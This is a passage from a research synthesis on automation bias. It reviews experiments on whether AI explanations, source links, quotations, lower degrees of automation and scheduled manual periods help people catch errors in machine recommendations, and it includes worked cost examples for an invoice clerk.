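A red mark can direct the clerk to an invoice, but she still has to work out what is wrong with it. Her program could also show the reason for each payment it proposes. If it proposes paying $2,400 because of a fuel surcharge, she can look for that surcharge in the purchase order. In many experiments, explanations have made people more likely to agree with the machine, whether it was right or wrong, rather than helping them catch its errors by noticing bad reasons, as researchers had long hoped. The main exceptions are explanations that make an answer easy to check.

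### Agreeing with a better machine

Many studies have found that people make better decisions when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues compared eight of these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) and found that in every one, the AI alone would have done better than people with its help. In one of the studies, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated house prices with help from models that showed which features mattered most. Bansal and colleagues report that the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with a model and $200,000 for the model alone.

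When a machine is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores. Higher scores in these cases can't show that explanations help people find errors.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to do one of three tasks: judge whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, do the same for 50 book reviews, or answer 20 logic questions from the LSAT. The AI classified 84% of the reviews correctly and answered 65% of the logic questions correctly. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the remaining groups also saw explanations. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases that supported the AI's answer for the reviews, and one or two sentences of argument for the logic questions.

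On the beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy on their own, 89% with the system's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when the most influential words were highlighted too. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the recommendation and score alone in any of the three tasks.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people corrected more of the AI's errors with highlighting than without it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those errors were obvious and that participants therefore learned to rely on the AI less.

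Highlighting can mislead readers. One book review in the study began with praise but ended with criticism, and the AI wrongly classed it as positive. If the screen highlights only the praise, a reader can easily stop there and miss the ending.

Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because people can doubt an answer without knowing the right one.

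Better explanations did not solve the problem either. Some groups saw the phrases that a researcher had picked by hand as the most convincing, but they were no more accurate than people who saw the software's choices. On the beer reviews, though, 70% of them found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

This was a hard test for explanations, however, because the confidence score already gave people most of what they needed to choose which answers to doubt. Seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. The experiment shows that explanations added little to a good confidence score, but they might still have helped people who saw only the AI's recommendation.

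*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 journal studies with 19,774 participants and found a similar pattern. Explanations may make a system more acceptable to users, but often they neither improve decisions nor reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple can even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Romeo and Conti left out conference papers, where computer scientists publish many of these experiments, including the one by Bansal and colleagues. Their review is therefore largely separate evidence, but it misses much of the research.

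### The price of checking

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a reason for these results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of each option against its benefit. Someone who receives a recommendation can do the task herself, check the answer or accept it. Accepting takes almost no effort but sometimes leads to a mistake. They therefore expect an explanation to reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

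Highlighting words in a beer review doesn't make it faster to check whether the review is positive, because a person still has to read it, which takes about 17 seconds with or without highlighting. Similarly, if the clerk's program displays only the explanation that an amount "includes a surcharge", she still has to search the same documents, but if it displays the line of the delivery note that gives the amount, she can compare two numbers in a few seconds.

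Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which led out, and a simulated AI gave the right one 80% of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw its proposed path drawn on the maze, and whenever the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall. Some participants worked on small and medium mazes (10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares), and others on large ones (50 by 50).

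A drawn path should reduce overreliance most in large mazes, where following a line to see whether it hits a wall is far easier than searching for the exit. A small maze is easy to solve without help, so the path saves little work.

The published results are estimates from a statistical model, apparently in log-odds. The conversion in the table assumes that a participant without the path would follow half of the AI's wrong answers.

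| Size of maze | Estimated benefit of the path (95% interval) | Wrong answers followed with the path, if 50% without it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% (10% to 84%) |
| Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% (11% to 58%) |
| Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% (6% to 29%) |

The path clearly helped in the large mazes, and people using it also chose the right exit more often overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that it made no difference in the small mazes, but the interval includes both a large benefit and serious harm, probably because people followed too few wrong answers there to give a precise estimate. The benefit rises with maze size, as the account predicts, but the intervals overlap, so the evidence for that trend is weaker than the evidence that the path helped in large mazes.

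In a second experiment, 170 new participants got a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on) instead of a drawn path, and had to trace the route through the maze themselves. They followed wrong answers significantly more often than people who saw the path. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. Both versions of the explanation described the same route, so the results are good evidence that the effort of using an explanation matters.

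### What a correct answer is worth

If people weigh effort against reward, paying them more for correct answers should make them check more. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid 114 people a bonus for each correct answer on large mazes, one cent in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants followed significantly fewer of the system's wrong answers when the bonus was higher. Under the conversion used in the table, someone who followed half of the wrong answers for one cent would follow about 28% of them for 50 cents.

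The AI was wrong on four of the 16 mazes, so someone who accepted every answer would miss the bonus on a quarter of them. A perfect check was therefore worth an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the high bonus and a quarter of a cent at the low one. The studies' standard pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or a third of a cent per second. At that rate, as a rough estimate, checking was worthwhile if it took less than about 38 seconds per maze at the high bonus, or less than one second at the low one.

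A drawn path can change behaviour, probably because it makes checking faster. If solving a large maze takes minutes and following the path takes 20 seconds, the high bonus is worth the time only when the path is drawn. People don't calculate this precisely, though, and some checked for one cent because they enjoyed the mazes or wanted to be right.

In another experiment, participants could give up part of their pay to work with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for the drawn path than for the written directions, or roughly two cents per maze. They also gave up more for the path in medium mazes than in small ones. This matters for the theory because the credits given up measure how much effort an explanation saves without relying on the error rate that the theory is supposed to predict.

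Without such a measure, the account can explain almost any disappointing result. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues because judging reviews was too easy and the arguments about logic questions were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but nobody had measured the effort beforehand.

### Why mazes are a favourable case

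If an AI shows a path through a maze to support its choice of exit, anyone can confirm the choice by checking that the path reaches that exit without crossing a wall. They don't need to know how the AI found the path. Few explanations let people verify an answer this completely. Software that highlights part of an X-ray shows which area influenced its result, but a doctor can't tell from the highlighting whether the diagnosis is correct.

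The maze AI's errors were also unusually easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed its explanations to be accurate, so every wrong answer came with a path that broke the rules. A chatbot can give fluent, plausible reasons for a wrong answer that contain no error as obvious as a path through a wall.

In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the errors even easier to see. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. However, software that can detect a path crossing a wall has already found the error, so it could withhold the answer or search again. An employer with such a test should build it into the program before asking staff to check for these errors.

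### Explanations, links and contradictions from a chatbot

A chatbot can rarely prove its answer, but it can link to sources that someone else wrote. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues compared such links with explanations. They asked 308 participants factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, and showed them answers from a fictitious chatbot that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), three links, both or neither. The researchers prepared the material with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine.

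Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answer therefore often seemed more plausible than the right one, which helps explain why people caught so few of the errors.

| What came with the answer | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Confidence when the chatbot was wrong (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | 4.92 |
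| Explanation | 17% | 22% | 5.47 |
| Links | 32% | 27% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more, so they rejected fewer correct answers but also caught fewer errors. With links, people rejected fewer correct answers and caught more errors. When an explanation was added to the links, people rejected even fewer correct answers, but most of the improvement in catching errors disappeared.

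If the averages are accurate and a missed error costs the same as a false rejection, links alone beat the combination only when more than about 43% of answers are wrong. If a missed error costs 20 times as much, as it does for the clerk, the threshold falls to about 3.6%. Bare answers did worse than links on both measures, so an employer would have little reason to choose them except to save time.

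Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one on all four questions that offered them. When the chatbot was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a link, 24% if they had links but opened none, and about 20% if they had no links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may come from careful people clicking more.

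Even people who opened a link followed the wrong answer 63% of the time. Some may have missed the relevant fact on the page or not taken it in. Similarly, operators of the simulated life-support system opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. The three links were also picked at random from those Perplexity supplied, so they may not always have settled the question quickly.

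People probably open sources less often at home than under observation. In a preliminary study, 16 participants who used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to researchers opened sources at a rate of about 64%, compared with about 26% in the online experiment. The tasks also differed, but an employer that watches a few people try a new tool could easily overestimate how much checking its staff will do later.

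Kim and colleagues also examined explanations that contradicted themselves. One explanation for the question about Brazil included the claim that the country had more than two-thirds of South America's population, followed by figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent.

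This evidence is weaker than the evidence on links. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations were inconsistent, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier. Many people still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted. Software that highlights contradictions might help, as Kim and colleagues suggest, but they did not test it. If newer models contradict themselves less often, a smaller share of their errors will include this clue.

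Blanchard and colleagues draw the same distinction as the maze experiments. They argue in their review that sources make an answer easier to verify, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. This fits a result from Kim and colleagues. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor links, people said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, but adding an explanation lowered this to 28%. Links don't reliably help, though. Blanchard and colleagues also describe a study in which interventions focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

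### Showing a verdict or showing the evidence

Even with a good link, the user has to search a page for the relevant sentence. An AI assistant can find and quote that sentence, and it can also give its own conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these outputs people should see. Participants judged the accuracy of single sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. The study's assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

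Across 1,918 sentences, the assistant alone was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average participant. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority view of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore let the AI decide the other sentences and asked whether it could still help people with these 280.

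The experiment used ten versions of the task, with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output. The screen displayed warnings in several places that this output could be misleading.

Individuals working unaided were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly and 61.5% of those it had judged wrongly. With only search results and quotations, the figures were 79.3% and 64.0%. Only the first increase was statistically significant. This version, which gave evidence without a verdict, was the only one that improved accuracy when the assistant was right without detectably reducing it when the assistant was wrong.

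People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did best when the assistant was right, with about 86% accuracy. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no assistant, despite the warnings. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. If the gains and losses cancelled exactly, a gain of about 15 percentage points on the sentences the assistant judged correctly implies a loss of about 22 points on those it misjudged.

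People who see a verdict can adopt it without reading the quotations, while those who see only the quotations have to draw their own conclusions. The quotations may also be accurate and useful even when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from them. A version with search results but no selected quotations neither helped nor harmed. This suggests that people benefited from having the relevant passages found for them, which fits the cost-benefit account.

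Jain and colleagues also tried a debate, in which people saw two outputs, an argument that the sentence was accurate and an argument that it was not. This avoided the harm from a single wrong verdict, but people did no better than they had without help. Two opposing arguments take longer to read than one, and the reader still has to decide between them.

### Practice can remove the benefit

Splitting the work between people and the AI improved accuracy even when the people had no assistance. The AI alone was 87.7% accurate. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when unaided people judged the 280 uncertain sentences by majority vote and the AI judged the rest, and to 91.3% when people judged those sentences with quotations.

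The quotations may not account for all of that last gain. The unaided judgements came from an earlier round of experiments, and people from that round could take part again in the later one, so some of those who saw quotations had more practice. Isolating the effect of the quotations would have required a comparison with equally practised people working without them at the same time.

A later round included that comparison. By then, unaided participants averaged 82.7% accuracy on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences. Showing the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made people significantly less accurate than working unaided.

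An employer that tests an assistant on new staff may therefore find a benefit that later disappears. The same screen could help the clerk in her first week and hinder her after a year, when she is better than the program at judging which documents to trust. Repeating the comparison every few months, with some staff working unaided, would reveal this change.

### What explanations and evidence cost

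Links add less time than one might expect because most people ignore them. For answers without an explanation, they added an average of 11 seconds ($0.11 at the clerk's wage) when the chatbot was right and 30 seconds ($0.30) when it was wrong. People seem to have spent the extra time mainly where it was useful, perhaps because they noticed a conflict and tried to resolve it.

Checking a difficult sentence takes much longer, even with the quotations on the screen. People in the round with quotations completed about 15 judgements an hour, or one every four minutes. At about six judgements for each of the 280 uncertain sentences, the work would take roughly 114 hours and cost about $4,100 at the clerk's wage. It would correct about 69 more sentences than using the AI alone, at around $60 each. That is a low price for correcting a sentence that could harm a patient, but a high one for correcting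 trivia.

Professionals may decide explanations aren't worth their time. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time to study the explanation for each patient's prediction and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Such evidence can help them decide whether to use the tool, but it doesn't show which predictions are wrong.

The harm from unwarranted confidence is harder to measure. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, when the chatbot was wrong, people who saw both an explanation and links were more confident in their final answers than people who saw neither, although the group that saw both was right only about a quarter of the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a study in which even explanations that contained no information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones.

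People can also mistake an explanation for a more or less faithful account of how the system reached its answer, as nine of the 16 participants in the preliminary study by Kim and colleagues did with ChatGPT's supporting details. A language model can produce a convincing justification that has little to do with how it reached the answer, and users have no reliable way to tell. This matters less than it seems for checking an invoice, because the clerk only needs to know whether the amount is right.

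However, the evidence has to be genuine, because an invented reference can look as reassuring as a real one to someone who doesn't open it. Kim and colleagues cite research that found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in the answers of popular AI search engines, and other work in which ChatGPT invented references. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers who submitted AI-generated filings with fabricated citations.

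Copying evidence directly from the source prevents some of these errors. Jain and colleagues built an assistant that displayed word-for-word quotations from web pages, and participants knew the quotations were genuine. But a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant, come from an unreliable page or leave out the sentence that matters.

Suppose the clerk's employer spends $20,000 on a display that puts the relevant line of the delivery note beside each recommendation. Each check then takes 10 seconds instead of 50, which saves $0.40 per invoice. If the clerk still catches as many errors and doesn't hold back more correct invoices than before, the display pays for itself after 50,000 invoices.

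The display saves wages, but it may cause the clerk to miss errors she used to catch. If the program has matched an invoice to the wrong delivery, it will display a real line from the wrong note, and that line will agree with the wrong amount. Suppose the procedure then raises her catch rate by 20 percentage points instead of 30. With one invoice in 50 wrong, the employer loses $2.00 per invoice in extra missed errors to save $0.40 in wages. With one in 1,000 wrong, it loses only $0.10. Before counting the cost of building it, the display is worth using if fewer than about one invoice in 250 is wrong. Above that rate, the clerk should still find and open the delivery note herself.

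## Giving the machine less to do, or handing work back at intervals

Most of the remedies so far try to change how the clerk checks the program. Her employer can also change what the program does. It could stop recommending amounts and only collect the documents, or it could hand the whole task back to her for ten minutes every hour. Neither change depends on her remembering a briefing or making an effort to stay alert, because at least some of the time she has no recommendation to accept. But she then has to do work that the program did faster and often better.

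### Degrees of automation

Researchers commonly divide a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes over a later one. With little automation, the clerk's program only fetches the purchase order and delivery note. As the degree rises, it also shows that the amounts differ, then recommends paying $1,400, and then makes the payment once she confirms.

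Designers have long hoped that a medium level of automation would keep most of the benefit while leaving people involved enough to notice a failure and take over. According to Manzey and colleagues, the few studies that had tested this by 2012 gave mixed results.

### Three aids with the same diagnosis

The first of their two experiments on the simulated life-support system compared three aids, with 14 students using each. All three aids named the fault. The second aid also listed the repair steps, and the third carried out those steps once the student confirmed them. These students worked manually for 40 minutes, then with one of the aids for two hours, then manually again. Another 14 students worked manually throughout.

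All three aids helped people order the right repair. In the first block, the groups' first repair orders were right for 81% to 87% of faults. With an aid, this rose to nearly 100%, while the manual group reached 91%.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and repair steps | Diagnosis, steps and execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the correct repair order | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
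| Time the oxygen was out of range during faults | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Followed the final, wrong diagnosis | 42.9% (6 of 14) | 50% (7 of 14) | 35.7% (5 of 14) |

Every aid gave the same diagnosis, so the most automated one had no advantage in identifying the fault. The first row shows only that its users accepted the answer sooner.

Students with the most automated aid also checked the most complex faults less completely. To confirm one of those diagnoses, a student had to open readings and then adjust the controls to see how the system responded. These students mostly opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments. They were the only students who never had to work the controls during a repair, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that the habit of leaving the controls alone carried over into their checking.

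Less complete checking did not lead to detectably more commission errors. The students with the most automated aid made the fewest, but the differences were not significant. Five errors among 14 people are compatible with a true rate of about 13% to 65%. The experiment gives no evidence that giving the machine less to do prevents these errors, but it was too small to rule out such an effect.

There is also good reason to expect little difference. People followed the wrong diagnosis, which all three aids displayed, with or without the repair steps.

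An employer could also remove the diagnosis, but people would then lose the aid's help on the faults it gets right. The manual group, which had no aid, diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly. People with the aid got nearly everything right when it was correct and 57% right when it first failed. If every mistake counts equally, people do better with the aid unless it is wrong on more than about one fault in five.

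### Information in place of a recommendation

A less drastic change keeps the machine's information and drops its advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots whose aircraft picked up ice in flight. One aid showed the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also showed them what to do about it.

Pilots made more correct decisions with both aids when the aids were accurate. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Their performance fell further with the aid that recommended an action. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 for military command decisions, where wrong advice did the most damage when the aid named a single best option.

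Withholding the recommendation reduced the harm in both experiments but did not remove it. The simpler icing aid still gave pilots a conclusion about where the ice was, and that could mislead them. The quotations in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues instead left readers to draw their own conclusions, and they caused no detectable harm when the assistant's own verdict was wrong.

Hospital software could likewise show a doctor that a patient's kidney function has fallen, or tell her to halve a dose. The two experiments with pilots suggest that the first design would do less harm when the software is wrong, but neither involved doctors. Pilots can also feel when the aircraft's behavior doesn't match the aid, while a doctor may have only an ambiguous test result. And if the software is usually right, a doctor who is shown only the kidney function would miss good advice far more often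 than she would avoid bad advice.

### Does more automation always mean a harder fall?

A meta-analysis published in 2014 pooled 18 experiments, including the one by Manzey and colleagues. As the degree of automation rose, people performed better while the machine worked, and their workload tended to fall, but they performed worse when they had to take over and knew less about what the system was doing. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

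The improvement in routine performance was very clear, but the evidence for the two losses is weaker. Both were significant only on one-tailed tests, which count an effect in only one direction and are easier to pass than the usual two-tailed tests.

The meta-analysis also found the greatest danger at the point where a machine goes from analysing information to choosing actions. The icing experiment is consistent with this, but the commission errors in the life-support simulation give it little support. The number of people who made those errors differed by one between the aid that only diagnosed and the aid that also recommended steps.

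Most of this research used simplified tasks. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant and did not find the trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning, who ran that study, doubt that data from simplified tasks can be used to predict performance in a complex system, because its behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Wickens and colleagues accept that the degree of automation had no effect in the simulator but reply that the study was not a proper test of their claim. The lumberjack effect therefore gives employers a reason to test what happens when a system fails, but they should not rely on it to predict the result.

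### Constant and varying reliability

Machines can also differ in how steadily they perform. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work through four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation. Participants kept a marker on target, managed the fuel and backed up an automatic monitor that was supposed to detect malfunctions. For some people, the monitor detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

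After about 20 minutes, people with the constant monitor were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers for the US Navy, includes figures from the same laboratory. People caught about 32% of the malfunctions that steady automation missed, but over 75% when they monitored by hand. Eight experienced pilots did better but also declined, from about 70% to about 55%.

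When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very well whether or not the machine's reliability varied. This supports the view that complacency comes from competition for attention, and it suggests that giving the person who checks a machine fewer other things to do would help.

Deliberately varying a program's reliability would rarely make sense. Suppose the clerk's program flags 90% of double bills and she catches 32% of the ones it misses, so that 6.8% get through. If her employer made the program alternate between flagging 90% and 50%, it would flag 70% on average, and she would have to catch about 77% of the rest to keep losses the same. Planting errors at a changing rate might keep her attentive without making the program worse, but this is a guess.

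### Ten minutes of manual control

Another way to interrupt steady automation is to switch it off for a while. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) used the same kind of flight simulation for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group had to monitor the engines by hand for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard had to take over. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

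Everyone caught few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, both groups that had taken back the task caught significantly more than before. Experienced pilots also improved, according to a paper in Morrison's collection.

That paper gives detection rates for an experiment of the same design with 18 people, and may be an early account of the same data. People caught about 35% of failures before the manual period and about 62% afterwards. These figures are rough, because the three groups probably had only about six people each.

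It is also not certain how long the gain lasted. People worked for another 40 minutes after the manual period. A second paper in the collection reports that they caught 60% of failures in the first ten of those minutes, compared with roughly 30% in the control group, and that the gap then narrowed. If so, the average over all 40 minutes should have been below 60%. The safest reading is that detection nearly doubled at first, but part of the gain was lost within 40 minutes.

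In a further experiment, people did the task manually twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between, and their detection stayed above its earlier level. The researchers suggested that repeating the manual periods could work indefinitely, but they tested this only within a single set of sessions. A clerk who had a manual period every hour for a year might get used to it.

Switching too often may harm performance. In a preliminary analysis of another experiment, where an automatic system took over the tracking for two minutes at a time, people who switched more often performed worse. But everyone chose when to switch in two of their four sessions, so people who were struggling may have switched more. Switching appeared to harm performance less when people controlled it themselves.

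Scheduled manual periods worked about as well as those triggered by poor performance. This is useful for employers, because a schedule doesn't require them to track performance continuously. However, the trigger was a detection rate below 57%, and people averaged about 35%, so the two groups probably received nearly the same treatment.

These experiments don't show why the manual period worked. It may have broken up a routine, or reminded people that the monitoring mattered. It also gave them ten minutes of practice at finding malfunctions without automation, much like the bursts of frequent targets in the baggage searches. The papers in Morrison's collection report detection rates but not false alarms, so we also can't rule out that people became more willing to report a malfunction on weak evidence.

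### Loss of skill

Manual periods may also keep people able to do the work. A clerk who has forgotten how to calculate a price from a contract can open every document and still not know whether the program is right, and more time, stronger warnings or a stricter manager won't help her. Checking therefore depends on people who can still do enough of the task to recognise a wrong answer.

In the life-support experiment, students whose aids had left the repairs to them were better at controlling the oxygen by hand in the last block than in the first, while students whose aid had done the repairs were slightly worse. The difference was significant only when Manzey and colleagues combined the two groups that had done their own repairs, and they describe the evidence as weak.

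None of the groups became detectably worse at diagnosing faults, and they became faster at it. They had kept practising, because checking the aid's answer used much the same knowledge as finding the fault. This suggests that people who check properly also maintain the skill they need for checking. But the participants had used the aid for only two hours, soon after learning the task. The experiment can't show what happens to someone who relies on an aid for years, or who approves its answers without checking them.

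Other studies disagree about the effect of the degree of automation. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris found that people took longer to make planning decisions after working with an expert system, and longest after using a version that resembled the most automated life-support aid. In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues found the opposite on an earlier version of the life-support task. People coped better with a complete breakdown after using an aid that acted by itself unless they vetoed it. That aid gave them a fixed time to veto, and they may have used this time to check, which could explain the result.

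### What a manual period costs

While the clerk works by hand, she misses problems that the program would have flagged, and these can outnumber the extra problems she catches afterward by being more alert. The table is based on the assumption that she catches 75% of problems by hand, acts on every flag when she has the program, and catches 35% of the unflagged problems before a manual period and 62% after it. These are roughly the rates from the flight simulation.

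| Share of problems the program flags | Caught with the program, before a manual period | Caught by hand | How long the gain must last to repay ten minutes by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.5% | 75% | 7 minutes |
| 90% | 93.5% | 75% | 69 minutes |
| 99% | 99.35% | 75% | 15 hours |

In the experiment, the gain began to shrink within 40 minutes. Handing the work back completely therefore makes sense if the program is mediocre or the aim is to preserve skill, but otherwise does harm.

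The employer can avoid most of this loss by leaving the program running during the manual period and hiding its flags until the clerk has finished. If she missed something the program flagged, she can correct it before any money goes out. This is the same procedure as having the clerk decide first, used for ten minutes at a time.

Manual periods also take more of the clerk's time and effort. In the life-support experiment, people rated their workload higher when they returned to manual control, and it rose most among those who had used the most highly automated aid. Suppose an invoice takes the clerk 50 seconds by hand and ten seconds with the program. In ten manual minutes she handles 12 invoices, at a cost of $4.80 in extra wages. In the next 40 minutes she handles 240 with the program. If her catch rate were 27 percentage points higher for all 40 minutes, and a missed error costs $1,000,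 the manual period would pay for itself if one invoice in 13,500 was wrong. If the gain lasted only ten minutes, the break-even error rate would be about one in 3,400. It would be about one in 3,900 if the gain lasted the full 40 minutes but she also held back one more of every 1,000 correct invoices, at a cost of $50 each.

With errors that rare, though, her 12 manual invoices would almost always be correct. The people in the flight simulation had malfunctions to find while they worked by hand, but the clerk may not become more alert if she finds nothing. Her employer could plant an error or two in the manual batch.

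## Why the same remedy works in one setting and fails in another

An employer choosing between these remedies has to rely on experiments with other people doing other work, and results often change with the setting. In the NASA studies, an explanation of automation bias reduced students' commission errors, but similar training had no effect on professional crews. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and others to conditions such as time pressure, experience and task complexity.

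A condition can change how often people miss errors, how much a remedy helps, or both. Most experiments measure only the first. If novices follow more wrong advice than experts do, a remedy has more errors to prevent among novices, but it may not prevent more of them.

### Time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied both the time pressure and the remedy. Their online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation at once, and others had to make their own decision before seeing it.

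In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some saw a timer that counted down 60 seconds for each alien, but they could keep working after it ran out. In the table, overreliance means following a recommendation that was wrong or second-best. The best medicine earned one point, and a second-best medicine earned half a point.

| | No timer: advice at once | No timer: deciding first | Timer: advice at once | Timer: deciding first |
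|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 41% | 36% | 59% | 44% |
| Average score per alien | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Time per alien | 76 seconds | 79 seconds | 41 seconds | 55 seconds |

The timer significantly increased overreliance among people who saw the advice immediately. Deciding before seeing the advice lowered overreliance by five percentage points without the timer and by 15 points with it, and only the 15-point drop was statistically significant. The remedy may help more when people are in a hurry, but the ten-point gap between the two effects has a standard error of about nine points, estimated from the published figures, so it could easily be chance.

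In the other experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. Overreliance was 14 points lower in both when people decided first, and the timer did not significantly increase it. People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it was removed, so they probably still felt some pressure in the untimed blocks. Something similar could happen at work if staff keep their rushed month-end habits for the rest of the month.

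Deciding first would also lower scores more under time pressure. At the speeds in the table, people with the timer would score about 22 points in 20 minutes if they saw the advice at once and about 17 if they decided first. Without the timer, both groups would score about 12. Deciding first therefore makes sense under time pressure only if a bad decision does much more harm than a delayed one.

The effect of time pressure also depends on when people feel it. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which everyone made a decision before seeing the AI's answer. Giving people less time for this initial decision did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to revise it usually made them rely on the AI less. If the clerk has to decide first and then has only seconds to consider the program's answer, she may keep her own mistakes.

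### Expertise

Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7% of them correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers classified 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

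Juniors and seniors were almost equally accurate when the software's suggestions were correct. A hospital that compared them while its software was working well might therefore conclude that juniors could check it as well as seniors. The figures don't show how accurate the readers would have been without the software, so part of each group's drop in accuracy may come from losing helpful advice rather than from being influenced by bad advice.

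Suppose a remedy prevented a third of the wrong classifications that each group made when the suggestion was wrong. Accuracy in those cases would rise by about 27 points among the inexperienced readers and 18 among the very experienced ones, so a trial on trainees would overstate the benefit for senior staff by about half. But the benefit of making readers form their own view first depends on how good that view is, so a remedy of that kind might help the experienced readers more. Dratsch and colleagues varied the advice, not the remedy, so their results can't show which group would benefit more.

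Results for other remedies are mixed. Quotations stopped helping fact-checkers once they had practice, but a period of manual control improved detection even among experienced pilots. These studies differed in many ways besides expertise, so they are weak evidence that remedies help experts less.

### Task complexity

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 medical students to prescribe medicines in simulated hospital software. Each of nine scenarios included one medicine that was dangerous for the patient. In some scenarios the software gave no alerts, in others it correctly warned about that medicine, and in the rest it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one.

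Students missed the dangerous medicine 49% of the time without alerts, 8% with a correct alert and 78% when the software failed to flag it. Complexity made little difference. When the software was wrong, students missed 79% of the dangerous medicines in simple scenarios (three medicines) and 75% in complex ones (eight medicines). Interrupting students with another task did not significantly change their errors either.

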